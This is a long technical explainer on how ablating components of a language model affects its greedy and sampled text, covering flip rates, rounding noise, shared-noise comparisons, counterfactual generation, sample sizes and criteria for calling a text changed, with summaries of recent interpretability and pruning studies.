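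Suppose researchers ablate a last-layer component only at the prompt's final token. The last layer's output at that token isn't used at later positions, so only the first new token can flip directly. On prompt A, it would not flip, and the whole text would stay the same. On prompt B, it would flip, and the model would generate the rest with no component ablated. If the component is in an earlier layer, the ablation also changes keys and values in the layers above it, so a later token can flip even if the first one doesn't.

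When researchers ablate a component only on the prompt, the prompt's keys and values change and stay changed for the whole generation. The component works normally for the new tokens. The last position of the prompt predicts the first new token, so researchers need to say whether they ablated the component there.

**At every step.** The ablation disturbs each new prediction directly. It also adds to the altered keys and values that later predictions read.

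In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) approximate the error at a given step as the sum of the errors from the altered component at that step, the altered vectors for the prompt, and the altered vectors for the tokens generated so far. The prompt's contribution is fixed once the model has processed the prompt, but the contribution from generated tokens can keep growing. It grows faster after a flip, when the tokens themselves differ.

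These choices about where the ablation acts can matter more than the flip rate. With a 1% flip rate, 99% of 500-token texts stay unchanged if the ablation can affect only one prediction, but only 0.7% stay unchanged if it acts at every step. The one-pass test is valid for all three choices as long as the ablation acts at the same positions in the test as in generation.

### Deviations over the course of a text

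He et al. studied severe ablations, removing whole layers without retraining the model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing eight attention layers barely changed the average score on multiple-choice questions, which went from 69.3 to 69.8. On tasks where the model had to write an answer, the average fell from 22.3 to 13.2. Removing eight feed-forward layers instead lowered the multiple-choice average to 64.3 and the written-answer average to 0.8.

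To see how the damage developed, they removed eight attention layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and gave the original and pruned models a simple word problem about a girl selling hair clips. They compared the two models' outputs at each step using KL divergence and cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The outputs were much more alike at the first step, when both models had read the same prompt, than at later steps. The pruned model began "Let's denote the number of clips Alicia" and soon wrote only meaningless strings of digits and symbols. With only four attention layers removed, the model still solved the problem.

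The differences seem to have jumped after the first step and stayed large rather than rising steadily, and this result comes from one prompt. Once two texts have diverged, a step-by-step comparison compares predictions for different points in different sentences, which would differ even if both texts were good. Comparing deviations over time therefore can't separate damage to the model from an ordinary change of wording. The meaningless output is clearer evidence of damage.

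Accumulating errors may not be the only cause of the gap between task types. A multiple-choice score depends on just a few option tokens, He and colleagues point out, while a written answer depends on the whole vocabulary. On NQ-Open, a question set whose answers are usually only a few words long and so leave little room for errors to build up, the score still fell from 27.9 to 20.9 without the eight attention layers.

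Another experiment avoided the problem of different contexts by running the intact model on its own text and removing just one layer at each step, for that step only. Probabilities still shifted considerably for many layers, so later tokens can be vulnerable even when the model hasn't made an earlier mistake.

### Between one token and a free text

Some measures cover a whole continuation without letting the ablated model write. The simplest adds up the KL divergence at each position of a fixed answer by teacher forcing. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls this next-token patching and contrasts it with joint-token patching, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to entire continuations. For two tokens,

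joint KL = KL for the first token + average KL for the second token

where the average runs over first tokens drawn from the intact model. Each further token adds another such average. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, so researchers have to estimate the joint measure from a sample. Sun used the cheaper next-token version in the experiments.

Joint-token patching covers many possible contexts instead of one, but all of them come from the intact model, so it doesn't show what the ablated model does after it flips a token. It also doesn't predict whether the greedy text changes. If 100 positions all had prompt A's probabilities, regardless of the preceding tokens, the joint KL would be about 29 and the greedy text would stay the same. If they had prompt B's probabilities instead, the joint KL would be only about 0.1, but the first token would flip.

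Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, average a feature's effect over a continuation that the model has already written. For a feature with activation h at one position of the prompt and a continuation of T tokens,

average effect = (1/T) Σₜ h × (rate at which token t's logit changes with h)

Cho and colleagues subtract the mean logit of the whole vocabulary before taking the rate, so that a shift in all logits together doesn't count. The product estimates how far the logit would fall if the feature were absent and the effect were linear, so it approximates an ablation on the prompt. They use it to group continuations that depend on similar features, which doesn't require knowing where the text would change.

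A feature's average effect is not enough to predict whether removing it will change the text. A feature that adds 3 to the logit of one token out of 50 has an average effect of 0.06, as does a feature that adds 0.06 to all 50. Removing the first could change a token that leads by 2 logits, while removing the second could change only tokens that lead by less than 0.06.

### How often an unaltered model changes its own text

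Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can depend on the hardware and on the batch size, which is the number of prompts the computer processes together.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of batch size and number and type of graphics processors. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave different answers across these combinations to over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test. With 32-bit numbers, this fell to 2.2%. In one 16-bit example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the top token changed. The probability of "know" fell by 3.1 percentage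 points without any ablation, more than the 2.1 points the top token loses on prompt B.

The 90% figure overstates the difference between two particular runs, since it includes every problem on which any of the 12 settings disagreed. Reasoning models also write long answers, and at 5,000 tokens, a flip rate of 0.05% per token would change 92% of texts.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the flip rate directly by running a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 32,640 positions of ordinary text, both alone and in batches of 32.

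| Number format | Flips | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0 | 0% |
| 16-bit (float16) | 45 | 0.14% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 320 | 0.98% |

They cite earlier measurements of 0.3% to 1.3% for five other models. When they repeated a run without changing the batch size, they found no flips, so the differences come from the changed conditions and not from chance. The rates also depend on input length. With bfloat16 and a length of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the leading logits at about half the positions, but a batch of 32 changed it at none. At 512 tokens, no batch size changed the gap.

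*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a similar example from a larger model, Qwen3-8B. It compared one prompt run alone with the same prompt run in four kinds of batch. The text changed only in the batch of eight identical prompts, where it differed from token 58 onward. One prompt shows that such a change can happen but not how often.

Changing the number format can also alter the text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. Whether the chosen token changed at a given step depended mostly on the margin between the two leading tokens, relative to how much the format change shifted that margin. The error that had built up over 22 layers didn't distinguish the steps where the token changed from those where it didn't. Recomputing the final logits with 32-bit numbers when the margin was small raised the share of identical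 outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more.

An ablation study therefore needs to measure how often the text changes without an ablation. The most direct control is to run the ablation code but replace the component's output with its own original value. This should leave the text unchanged, so any changes that still occur are the noise floor. The control should use the same number format, hardware and batches as the real ablation. Reusing texts from the intact model on another machine could make rounding differences look like effects of the ablation.

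The one-pass test needs the same check because a computer processes a finished text all at once but generates a new one token by token, and rounding can differ between the two. Running the intact model over its own text shows how many disagreements come from rounding alone.

If some noise remains, subtracting its flip rate is a rough correction when flips are rare, but subtraction doesn't work for shares of changed texts. Suppose noise alone changes 54% of texts, and noise and ablation together change 70%. Noise alone then leaves 46% unchanged, and the two together leave 30% unchanged. If the two act independently, the ablation alone would leave 30/46, or 65%, unchanged and change 35%, whereas subtraction would give only 16 percentage points. The 35% is still approximate, because noise and ablation both tend to flip the same near-ties. Using 32-bit numbers and identical batches avoids most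 of the problem.

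## If text is sampled at random, how can a change be put down to the ablation?

Even an unaltered model writes different texts for the same prompt when its tokens are sampled, so one text from the intact model and one from the ablated model will usually differ even if the ablation had no effect. To separate the ablation's effect from chance, researchers can compare the two models' next-token probabilities directly, use the same random numbers to sample from both, or collect many texts from each.

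On prompt B, a difference between one sample from the intact model and one from the ablated model is almost no evidence that the ablation had an effect. Suppose the 0.42 of probability outside the two leading tokens is spread evenly over 20 others. Two draws from the intact model then give the same token with probability 0.30² + 0.28² + 20 × 0.021², or 0.177, so they differ about 82% of the time. If one of the draws comes from the ablated model instead, they differ 83% of the time.

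On prompt A, with the remaining 0.06 also spread over 20 tokens, the ablation raises the chance that a pair differs from 19% to 50%. This difference is real, but one pair isn't enough to detect it. The problem gets worse in longer texts, because after 20 positions like prompt A, two texts from the intact model would be identical only 1.5% of the time.

### Comparing the probabilities

Anyone who can ablate a model can also read its probabilities, so there is no need to estimate them from samples. The useful question is how often the two models would have to write different tokens if their random draws were matched as closely as possible. Paired sampling means drawing one token for each model so that each follows its own probabilities, while the two draws may depend on each other. Let p be the intact model's distribution and q the ablated model's. The highest possible chance that the pair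 agrees is 1 minus the total variation:

1. Both models can write token i together at most min(pᵢ, qᵢ) of the time, because neither can write it more often than its own probability allows.
2. The chance that they agree on any token is therefore at most Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ).
3. This sum falls short of 1 by the probability that tokens lost in the ablation, and those losses add up to the total variation.

The following rule makes the two models draw the same token as often as the limit allows. The intact model draws token i, and the ablated model keeps it with probability qᵢ/pᵢ, or always if qᵢ is at least pᵢ. Otherwise, the ablated model draws from the tokens that gained probability, in proportion to their gains. On prompt A, the intact model draws the top token 90% of the time, and the ablated model keeps it in 61% of those cases. The ablated model always keeps any other token. The two models therefore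 draw the same token 65% of the time, which equals the limit of 1 − 0.35.

Developers use this rule in speculative decoding, where a fast model proposes tokens and a slower one accepts or rejects them. Almeida Felicio notes that with sampling, the acceptance rate is exactly 1 minus the total variation. Under greedy decoding, a proposal is accepted only if both models have the same top token. These two criteria can give very different results, as they do for prompts A and B.

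| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy token changes | Never | Always |
| Best-matched samples that differ | 35% | 2% |
| Independent samples that differ | 50% | 83% |
| Two independent samples from the intact model that differ | 19% | 82% |

The ablation has the larger effect on prompt A when the model is sampled at a temperature of 1, but on prompt B under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding still picks prompt A's top token after it loses 35 points of probability, whereas a 2-point shift on prompt B changes the chosen token every time.

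### How temperature reverses the ranking

Lowering the temperature gradually changes one ranking into the other. The table gives the smallest possible share of differing pairs at each temperature, under the same assumption about the remaining tokens. In these two examples, this minimum share equals the probability drop at that temperature.

| Temperature | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 2.1% |
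| 0.5 | 10% | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | Below 0.01% | 24% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

The ablation has a larger effect on prompt A than on prompt B at a temperature of 0.5, but a smaller one at 0.3. On prompt A the top token still leads by 1.11 logits after the ablation, so a low temperature makes that token almost certain to be sampled. On prompt B the ablation reverses a very small lead, and a low temperature magnifies the reversal.

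Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, worked out this effect for users who want to know whether a company has quietly changed the model behind its service. They derive a signal-to-noise ratio for telling two models apart from sampled tokens. For a very small change c in one token's logit, its square is

c² × p(1 − p) / T²

where p is that token's probability at temperature T. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to this value. If two tokens are exactly tied, p(1 − p) stays at 0.25, so lowering T from 1 to 0.3 makes the signal eleven times as strong. For prompt A's top token, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the same step makes the signal about 260 times weaker. As T approaches 0, the value goes to infinity for nearly every kind of change if there is a tie, and to zero if there is a clear winner.

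The theorem covers exact ties and tiny changes. Prompt B isn't quite tied, but the ablation shifts its logits by more than the margin, so it behaves similarly.

Chauvin and colleagues used this result to build a test for model changes. They sent random prompts to a service three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that gave more than one answer. Finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tried. Tracking the answers to these prompts detected model changes about as well as methods that use log-probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only text. An ablation study could use such prompts to check whether an ablation had any effect. They would be a poor guide to how much the component matters, since a trivial disturbance also changes the answer.

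### From one token to a whole text

If researchers match the draws as closely as possible at every step, the chance that both models write the same text is

Σ over texts y of Πₜ min(p(yₜ | earlier tokens), q(yₜ | earlier tokens))

For each possible text, the formula takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token and multiplies these together. Both models are given the same earlier tokens, because the formula covers only pairs of texts that have been identical so far. Each further token multiplies the chance that the two texts are still identical by at most 1, so that chance can't increase as the texts get longer.

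If every position had the same total variation d, regardless of the preceding tokens, a text of L tokens would have a (1 − d)ᴸ chance of staying the same. With prompt A's probabilities at each position, 1.3% of 10-token texts would stay the same. With prompt B's probabilities, 81% of 10-token texts and 12.5% of 100-token texts would stay the same.

That last figure makes the ablation look more disruptive than it is. Matching whole texts instead of single steps can give much higher agreement, because a token's losses at one position in some texts can be offset at another. The highest possible agreement is then 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions over complete texts, which is about 82% for 100 positions like prompt B. The two models' texts differ only in how often the top token appears. It appears 30 times on average in the intact model's texts and 28 times in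 the ablated model's, but both counts vary by about 4.5 from text to text. Even a reader who knew both models perfectly could tell which one wrote a text only about 59% of the time. Low step-by-step agreement therefore shows that individual texts change, but the ablated model may still write much the same range of texts.

### Giving both models the same random numbers

A more practical way to pair samples is the shared-noise comparison, in which both models sample with the same random numbers. It usually relies on the Gumbel-max trick, which separates the model's computation from the chance involved in choosing a token:

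1. For each token in the vocabulary, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g = −ln(−ln u). This noise follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
2. Add the noise to the token's logit.
3. Choose the token with the highest total.

Each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. For each token, exp(−total) is a random waiting time with rate exp(zᵢ), where zᵢ is the token's logit, so the token with the highest total has the shortest wait. The probability that a token has the shortest wait is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. At temperatures other than 1, the noise is multiplied by T before it is added to the logits, so at T = 0 only the logits count.

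Once the noise is fixed, the rest is deterministic, so any difference between the intact and the ablated model's choice comes from the ablation. On prompt B, the top token leads the runner-up by 0.069 logits before the ablation and trails by 0.031 after it. Between these two tokens, the choice changes only if the runner-up's noise minus the top token's noise is between −0.031 and 0.069. For the leading pair on prompt A, the choice changes if this difference is between 1.11 and 3.11, a range twenty times as wide.

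In both examples, shared noise also makes the two models choose different tokens as rarely as possible, because the ablation lowers only one logit. If the intact model chose any other token, the ablated model chooses it too. When many logits change, shared Gumbel noise can cause more disagreement than necessary, but the probability of disagreement is never more than 2d/(1 + d), where d is the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions. If d is 0.02, between 2% and 4% of pairs differ.

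### What would this text have been?

Sometimes nobody recorded the noise used to generate a text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) describe a way to recover noise that could have produced it. At each position, they draw a total (logit plus noise) for the token that was written, then a lower total for every other token, each from the appropriate Gumbel distribution. They subtract the intact model's logits to get the noise, then run the altered model with it.

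Many noise values could have produced the same text, so the method gives a range of possible results. If the intact model wrote prompt A's top token, the ablated model would have written it too in 61% of cases. The ablated model would have matched any other token the intact model wrote.

Ravfogel and colleagues distinguish between interventions and counterfactuals, which researchers often confuse. An intervention shows what the altered model writes in general. A counterfactual is what a particular text would have been if the model had been altered beforehand. Fresh samples from the ablated model show only the effect of the intervention.

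The probabilities alone don't determine the answer to the second question either, because it also depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. Suppose a sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token at a random point. On prompt A, with the tokens in order of their original probability, the point 0.92 falls on the runner-up in the intact model. In the ablated model the top token is shorter, so the runner-up covers 0.55 to 0.73 and 0.92 falls on another token. The sampler therefore no longer picks the runner-up at that point, even though the ablation made it more likely. A different order of tokens could give a different result.

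The Gumbel method avoids this. A token can replace the original only if the ablation raised its probability relative to the original's. Other methods have this property too, so Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice with a standard model of decision-making from psychology, in which independent noise affects the appeal of each option. They show that under this model the noise must be Gumbel noise to match softmax. When researchers generate the text themselves, there is often a simpler justification. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses the Gumbel method, so the counterfactual is what the program would have printed with the ablation.

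### Side effects in edited models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether common ways of altering a model change text that should be unrelated to the alteration. They edited single facts in GPT2-XL, so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand. They also pushed models' internal vectors towards truthfulness or towards biographies of women, and compared LLaMA3-8b with its instruction-tuned version. In each case, they gave the original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and sampled up to 25 more tokens. They then recovered the noise behind those samples and reused it to generate the counterfactual text from the altered model.

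Fact edits changed the text least, with an edit distance of 10–15%. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, scaled by length. The larger alterations led to quite different sentences. After "It was also included on", the original LLaMA3-8b continued with a limited edition vinyl single, and the instruction-trained version with a live album. An unaltered model would have reproduced its own text exactly, apart from rounding, so chance doesn't explain these changes.

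Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at 75 texts in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. With the same noise, the edited model gave Rome as the location in 54.6% of cases and Paris in the rest. Where the city changed, other details often changed too. They attribute this to side effects of the edit or to associations between a city and what the model writes about it. The second explanation seems reasonable for many of the examples, since a visitor to a museum in Rome would describe different surroundings.

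None of these alterations was an ablation of a single component, so the effects of such an ablation may differ in size. The edit distance also counts the first change together with all the later changes it caused.

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, have since applied the recovery method to essays written by students rather than sampled from a model. They treat a language model as the writer and recover noise that would have made it produce the essay. They then change the score requested in the prompt and reuse the noise to get a better or worse version of the same essay. Multiplying the noise by a larger factor makes the new version more like the original. They changed only the prompt, but their work shows that a shared-noise comparison could start from text written by people.

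### When the texts have diverged

The easiest way to share noise is to start both programs from the same random seed, the number a program uses to generate all its random numbers. This works well until the texts first differ. After that, both programs still use the same noise at each numbered position, but the same position no longer marks corresponding points in the two texts.

Suppose the intact model writes "an old house by the lake" and the ablated model writes "a very old house". The noise that helped select "house" at the third position now applies after "a very", where different words are likely. From there on, the two texts can differ much as independent samples would. Researchers can put the first difference down to the ablation, but a large difference by the end of the page doesn't show that the ablation had a large effect.

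Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid the problem by combining shared noise with teacher forcing. They want to check whether a company runs the model it claims to run. They feed the company's text to a trusted copy of the model, add the same noise at each position, and see which token the copy would have drawn. If that token differs from the one in the text, they record how much higher its total is.

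Replacing the trusted copy with an ablated model would show what share of the intact model's sampled tokens the ablation changes. It would also extend the one-pass test from greedy text to text sampled with fixed noise.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't test ablations, but their method is sensitive to fairly small changes. Within 300 tokens, it almost perfectly separated a model from a copy with 4-bit weights. Detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was harder for one model when the two sides of the comparison ran on different processors.

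Using the same random noise on both sides of a comparison doesn't remove rounding differences. When both sides ran the same model, some tokens still differed, though fewer than 2%. A shared-noise study therefore needs the same control as a study that uses greedy decoding, which is a run with the ablation code active but the component's output unchanged.

### Comparing many independent samples

Sometimes researchers want to know how often texts have a certain property, such as a first-person narrator. They can't read this off the next-token probabilities, so they have to generate texts and count. If the true rates are a and b, the number of independent texts needed from each model is roughly

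n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The value 1.96 gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 45% takes about 1,560 texts per model, and halving the difference roughly quadruples that number. For the top token alone, 22 samples per model would be enough on prompt A, but prompt B would need about 7,600.

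These texts can all come from one prompt, but then the result holds only for that prompt. A claim about stories in general needs many prompts, and several texts from one prompt are less informative than the same number from different prompts.

Sampling both models with the same random noise can reduce the number of samples needed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that sharing noise lowers the variance of the difference between two models' scores by twice the covariance of those scores. If both models tend to succeed or fail on the same draws, much of the random variation cancels. Each model still generates every text with its usual probability, so the average difference between their scores doesn't change.

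Sharing noise would greatly reduce the number of samples needed on prompt B, because the draw can then change only from the top token to another one. Six such changes, with none in the other direction, are significant at the 5% level. About 380 pairs give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. Independent sampling would need 7,600 samples from each model.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, but there was none for very different models. Ablating one head usually leaves a model close to the original, so the reduction should be relatively large, though it may shrink for long texts that diverge early.

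Researchers who don't know which property will change can test whether the two sets of texts come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this for companies' models, using tests based on the similarity between texts. These tests calculate the average similarity between texts from the same model, take the mean of the two models' averages, and subtract the average similarity between texts from different models. If the two models are identical, the result is zero on average, however varied their texts are.

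For a single token, the similarity of two draws is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Adding the two within-model averages and subtracting twice the between-model average gives 0.145 on prompt A and 0.0005 on prompt B. Both within-model averages are necessary because the ablation can change how much a model's own draws vary. On prompt A, it spread the probability more widely, so two draws from the ablated model differ 66% of the time, while one draw from each model differ only 50% of the time.

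Researchers can use a permutation test to check whether a result above zero could be due to chance. They pool the texts, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random split gives a result at least as large as the observed one.

### Probabilities against text as a detector

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared probabilities with sampled text as ways to detect small changes to a model. They made 290 altered versions of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters by training them further, adding noise to the weights or setting some weights to zero. Their own test sends the letter "x" ten times and averages the log-probabilities of the leading candidates for the first token, because rounding makes these values fluctuate. They compared it with the similarity test on 50-token answers to 25 prompts, and with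 accuracy on 100 algebra questions.

The score below is the chance that an altered model looks more different from the original than an unaltered one does. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Score | Output tokens per test |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 20 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | 9,900 |
| Similarity of sampled texts | 0.670 | 20,000 |

The log-probability test was clearly better than the text test and used a thousandth of the output. Its lead over accuracy is within the margin of error. The log-probability and text tests differed most when weights were set to zero, the alteration most like an ablation. The log-probability test reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of the weights, while the text test did so only when half were removed. Ten answers per prompt is a small sample by the formula above, so a larger budget would have helped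 the text test.

The text test is also weak partly because it sampled at a temperature of 1 from prompts that nobody had chosen for their sensitivity. The 2026 test on tied prompts uses only text but performs about as well as log-probabilities. Text tests and log-probability tests differ mainly in how much each observation reveals. A log-probability can directly register a shift of a hundredth of a logit, while a shift that small only occasionally changes a sampled token. For the same reason, a reader of the model's texts may never notice a shift that the log-probability test detects easily.

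## What counts as a changed text, and does the probability drop predict it?

Whether a text counts as changed depends on the criterion, because an ablation can change every word of an answer without changing its meaning, or change one digit and make the answer wrong. No published study seems to have used any such criterion to test whether the probability drop from ablating a single component correlates with changes in freely generated text. Experiments on larger ablations suggest that next-token measures predict changes in the text best when they are taken on the same kind of prompt that the text is generated from and compare the followed token with the whole vocabulary.

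### From identical text to a shared trait

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, when the Azores were discovered. It answered "Around 1427". After they set half of its weights to zero, it answered "the 15th century", which they counted as wrong. The table compares this second answer and three invented ones with the original answer, assuming that the reference answer is "around 1427".

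| New output | Identical text | Same extracted answer | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Around 1427, I think" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "In about 1427" | No | No | Yes |
| "Not around 1427 but in 1500" | No | Yes | No |
| "the 15th century" | No | No | Depends on the judge |

Requiring identical text is the strictest criterion. A program can check it without judgement, and the first divergent token shows where the change began. It misses only shifts in probability that leave every token in place, as on prompt A. But it counts a new comma or any paraphrase as a change, just like a wrong date. Edit distance has a milder version of this problem. The paraphrase "In about 1427" is two word edits away from "Around 1427", while "Around 1500", which changes the date, is only one edit away.

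For questions with short answers, researchers usually compare only the answer. Wen and colleagues convert the output to lower case, remove punctuation and check whether it contains the reference answer. This check ignores harmless additions, but if the reference answer is "around 1427", it would reject "In about 1427" and accept "Not around 1427 but in 1500". The F1 score gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the output's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the output. However, it still gives "16th century" a score of 0.5 when the right answer is "15th century".

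Accuracy can also fail to reflect changes. If an ablation turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 20 answers have changed. Comparing each answer with the intact model's answer avoids this problem.

Judging whether two texts have the same meaning requires a person or another model. Under this criterion, a paraphrase does not count as a change, but neither does a different tone, style or level of expressed confidence. An automatic similarity score may be high for "The ship sank" and "The ship never sank" because they share most of their words. The criterion is hard to use for stories. Two stories sampled from the intact model already differ in meaning, so almost every pair would count as changed.

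The loosest criterion is a trait score, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for the presence of characters. It needs no reference text, so it suits open-ended writing, but two stories with entirely different plots can both score 5. A low score can also result from general damage rather than the loss of a trait. Chang and Bergen's ablated models repeated one token over and over. Such text has no characters, so it would score as low as a well-written repair manual, and the ablation would appear to have removed only storytelling when it had destroyed the model's ability to write.

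A judge's errors can shrink a real effect or create a false one. Suppose 50% of the intact model's texts and 30% of the ablated model's have a first-person narrator. A judge that is wrong about 10% of texts, with or without such a narrator and whichever model wrote them, would report 50% and 34%, a difference of 16 points instead of 20. Errors are worse when their rate depends on the model. If both true rates are 50%, but the judge overlooks 30% of the narrators in the ablated model's damaged texts instead of 10%, it reports 50% and 40%, a difference that doesn't exist.

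### Answers that only multiple choice still finds

Wen and colleagues tested whether a pruned model that gives a wrong answer has lost the right one. They removed weights with WANDA, which scores each weight by its size and the activity of the signals it multiplies. They used questions about supplied passages in nine languages, because the same pruning damages some languages much more than others. Pruning lowered the accuracy of written answers by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

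They tested the same questions in several formats. In open generation, the model writes an answer by greedy decoding. In multiple-choice scoring, the researchers take whichever of four fixed answers has the highest log-probability, and the model writes nothing. They also drew ten samples per question and checked whether any contained the right answer. The multiple-choice figures below cover 200 questions per language, and the others cover 100.

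| Right answers | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least one of ten samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Among the questions that the intact model answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model answered about 28% correctly only in multiple choice. The share was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. For questions that the intact model had failed, the median rank was 17. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often lowers an answer's rank instead of erasing the answer.

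The ten-sample figure is weaker support for this than it looks. It is an upper bound on what a user would get, since someone who already knows the right answer has to pick it out of the ten samples. Large changes in probability also barely affect it. If a sample contains the right answer with probability q, at least one of ten independent samples contains it with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. When q falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the ten-sample probability falls only from almost 100% to 97%, although a user who draws one sample would see 60 fewer right answers in 100. The stable figure shows that the model can still produce many of the right answers, but not that their probabilities have hardly changed.

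The rank has limits too. A token at rank 3 can have any probability from almost zero to one third. The rank also covers only the first token of the answer, so if the reference is "around 1427", "around" can rank high whichever year the model would generate next.

Recovery also varied between languages. When greedy decoding failed after pruning, at least one of ten samples contained the right answer for 59% of the Swahili questions but only 12% of the Bengali and Telugu ones. In those two languages, pruning may have removed more of what the model needed.

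Some of the failures may have been changes of wording. When Wen and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the accuracy lost through pruning fell from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. They acknowledge that the example may have helped by showing the expected format or style. If so, the pruned model had sometimes given a correct answer in wording that the matching rule rejected. Scoring the answers by F1 and by exact match gave results in the same direction, but neither measure recognises a paraphrase.

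The gap between the two formats still matters when measuring an ablation by logit difference. Like multiple-choice scoring, logit difference compares only the chosen tokens, so the right answer can still score above the others even if the model no longer writes it. The probability drop would reflect that change.

The same pattern appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, where the answers to 39% and 50% of the questions became right only in multiple choice. It did not hold for the smaller Qwen3 models, which lost at least as much accuracy in multiple choice as in written answers. Pruning removes weights throughout the model, so these percentages don't indicate how often ablating one head or neuron would change an answer.

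### Two families of heads, two measures

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) come closer to an ordinary ablation in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They studied three models with up to 3 billion parameters: a standard transformer, one that started training with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one that runs a block of eight layers twice. They replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the attention heads in each model with averages.

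Kapl and colleagues chose the heads from two families. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model continue repeated patterns. Function-vector heads carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, such as naming a country's capital. To keep the families apart, they excluded the strongest 2% of heads in each family from the other family's ranking.

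They then measured two things:

- For generated answers, the model saw ten worked examples and a new question and wrote up to five tokens by greedy decoding. They scored the answers by F1 on 19 tasks.
- For token loss, they ran the model by teacher forcing on 10,000 web documents. Loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. Their score is the average loss around token 50 minus the average loss around token 500, so it measures how much the additional context helps.

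In all three models, ablating function-vector heads damaged the answers more than ablating induction heads did, even though it lowered the loss score less. A researcher who used that score to predict which family of heads mattered more for the answers would have chosen the wrong one.

The disagreement arises partly because the score is the difference between the loss around token 50 and the loss around token 500. An ablation that raises both equally leaves the score unchanged, however bad the predictions become. In the standard transformer with 9% of heads ablated, removing the function-vector heads raised the plain loss more than removing the induction heads, both early and late in the documents, apart from the first few tokens. The plain loss therefore agrees with the answers in that model. In the other two models, removing the induction heads raised the loss more at later positions, so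 the disagreement remains.

The two tests also ablated the heads differently. To test answers, Kapl and colleagues inserted averages from task prompts, only at the last position of the prompt and at each step of generation. To measure loss, they inserted averages from ordinary text at every position. Some of the difference in results could come from how they ablated the heads rather than from what they measured.

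The way they found the function-vector heads gives better evidence that next-token probabilities can predict generated answers. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, restored one head's average output from correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer's first token rose. They did this for every head on 29 tasks, none of which was among the 19 used for the generated answers. They chose heads by these individual effects, and ablating the chosen heads together damaged the model's generated answers on new tasks.

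This success may not extend to longer texts, because the model wrote at most five tokens and the first token often determines the answer. Kapl and colleagues also used restoration instead of ablation to select the heads, and then removed them in groups, so the experiment doesn't show how well one head's score predicts the effect of removing that head alone.

### Stories with fewer characters and events

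In their narrative experiments, Liu and colleagues measured both token loss and free generation on the same sets of components. They started with 13,530 short passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, memoirs and legal contracts. Three language models rated each passage from 1 to 5 on three traits: how far it centres on characters, how clearly its events follow one another, and how vividly it creates a world. The average of the three is the passage's narrativity. Liu and colleagues then selected every head, neuron and feature whose activity correlated with narrativity at 0.5 or higher.

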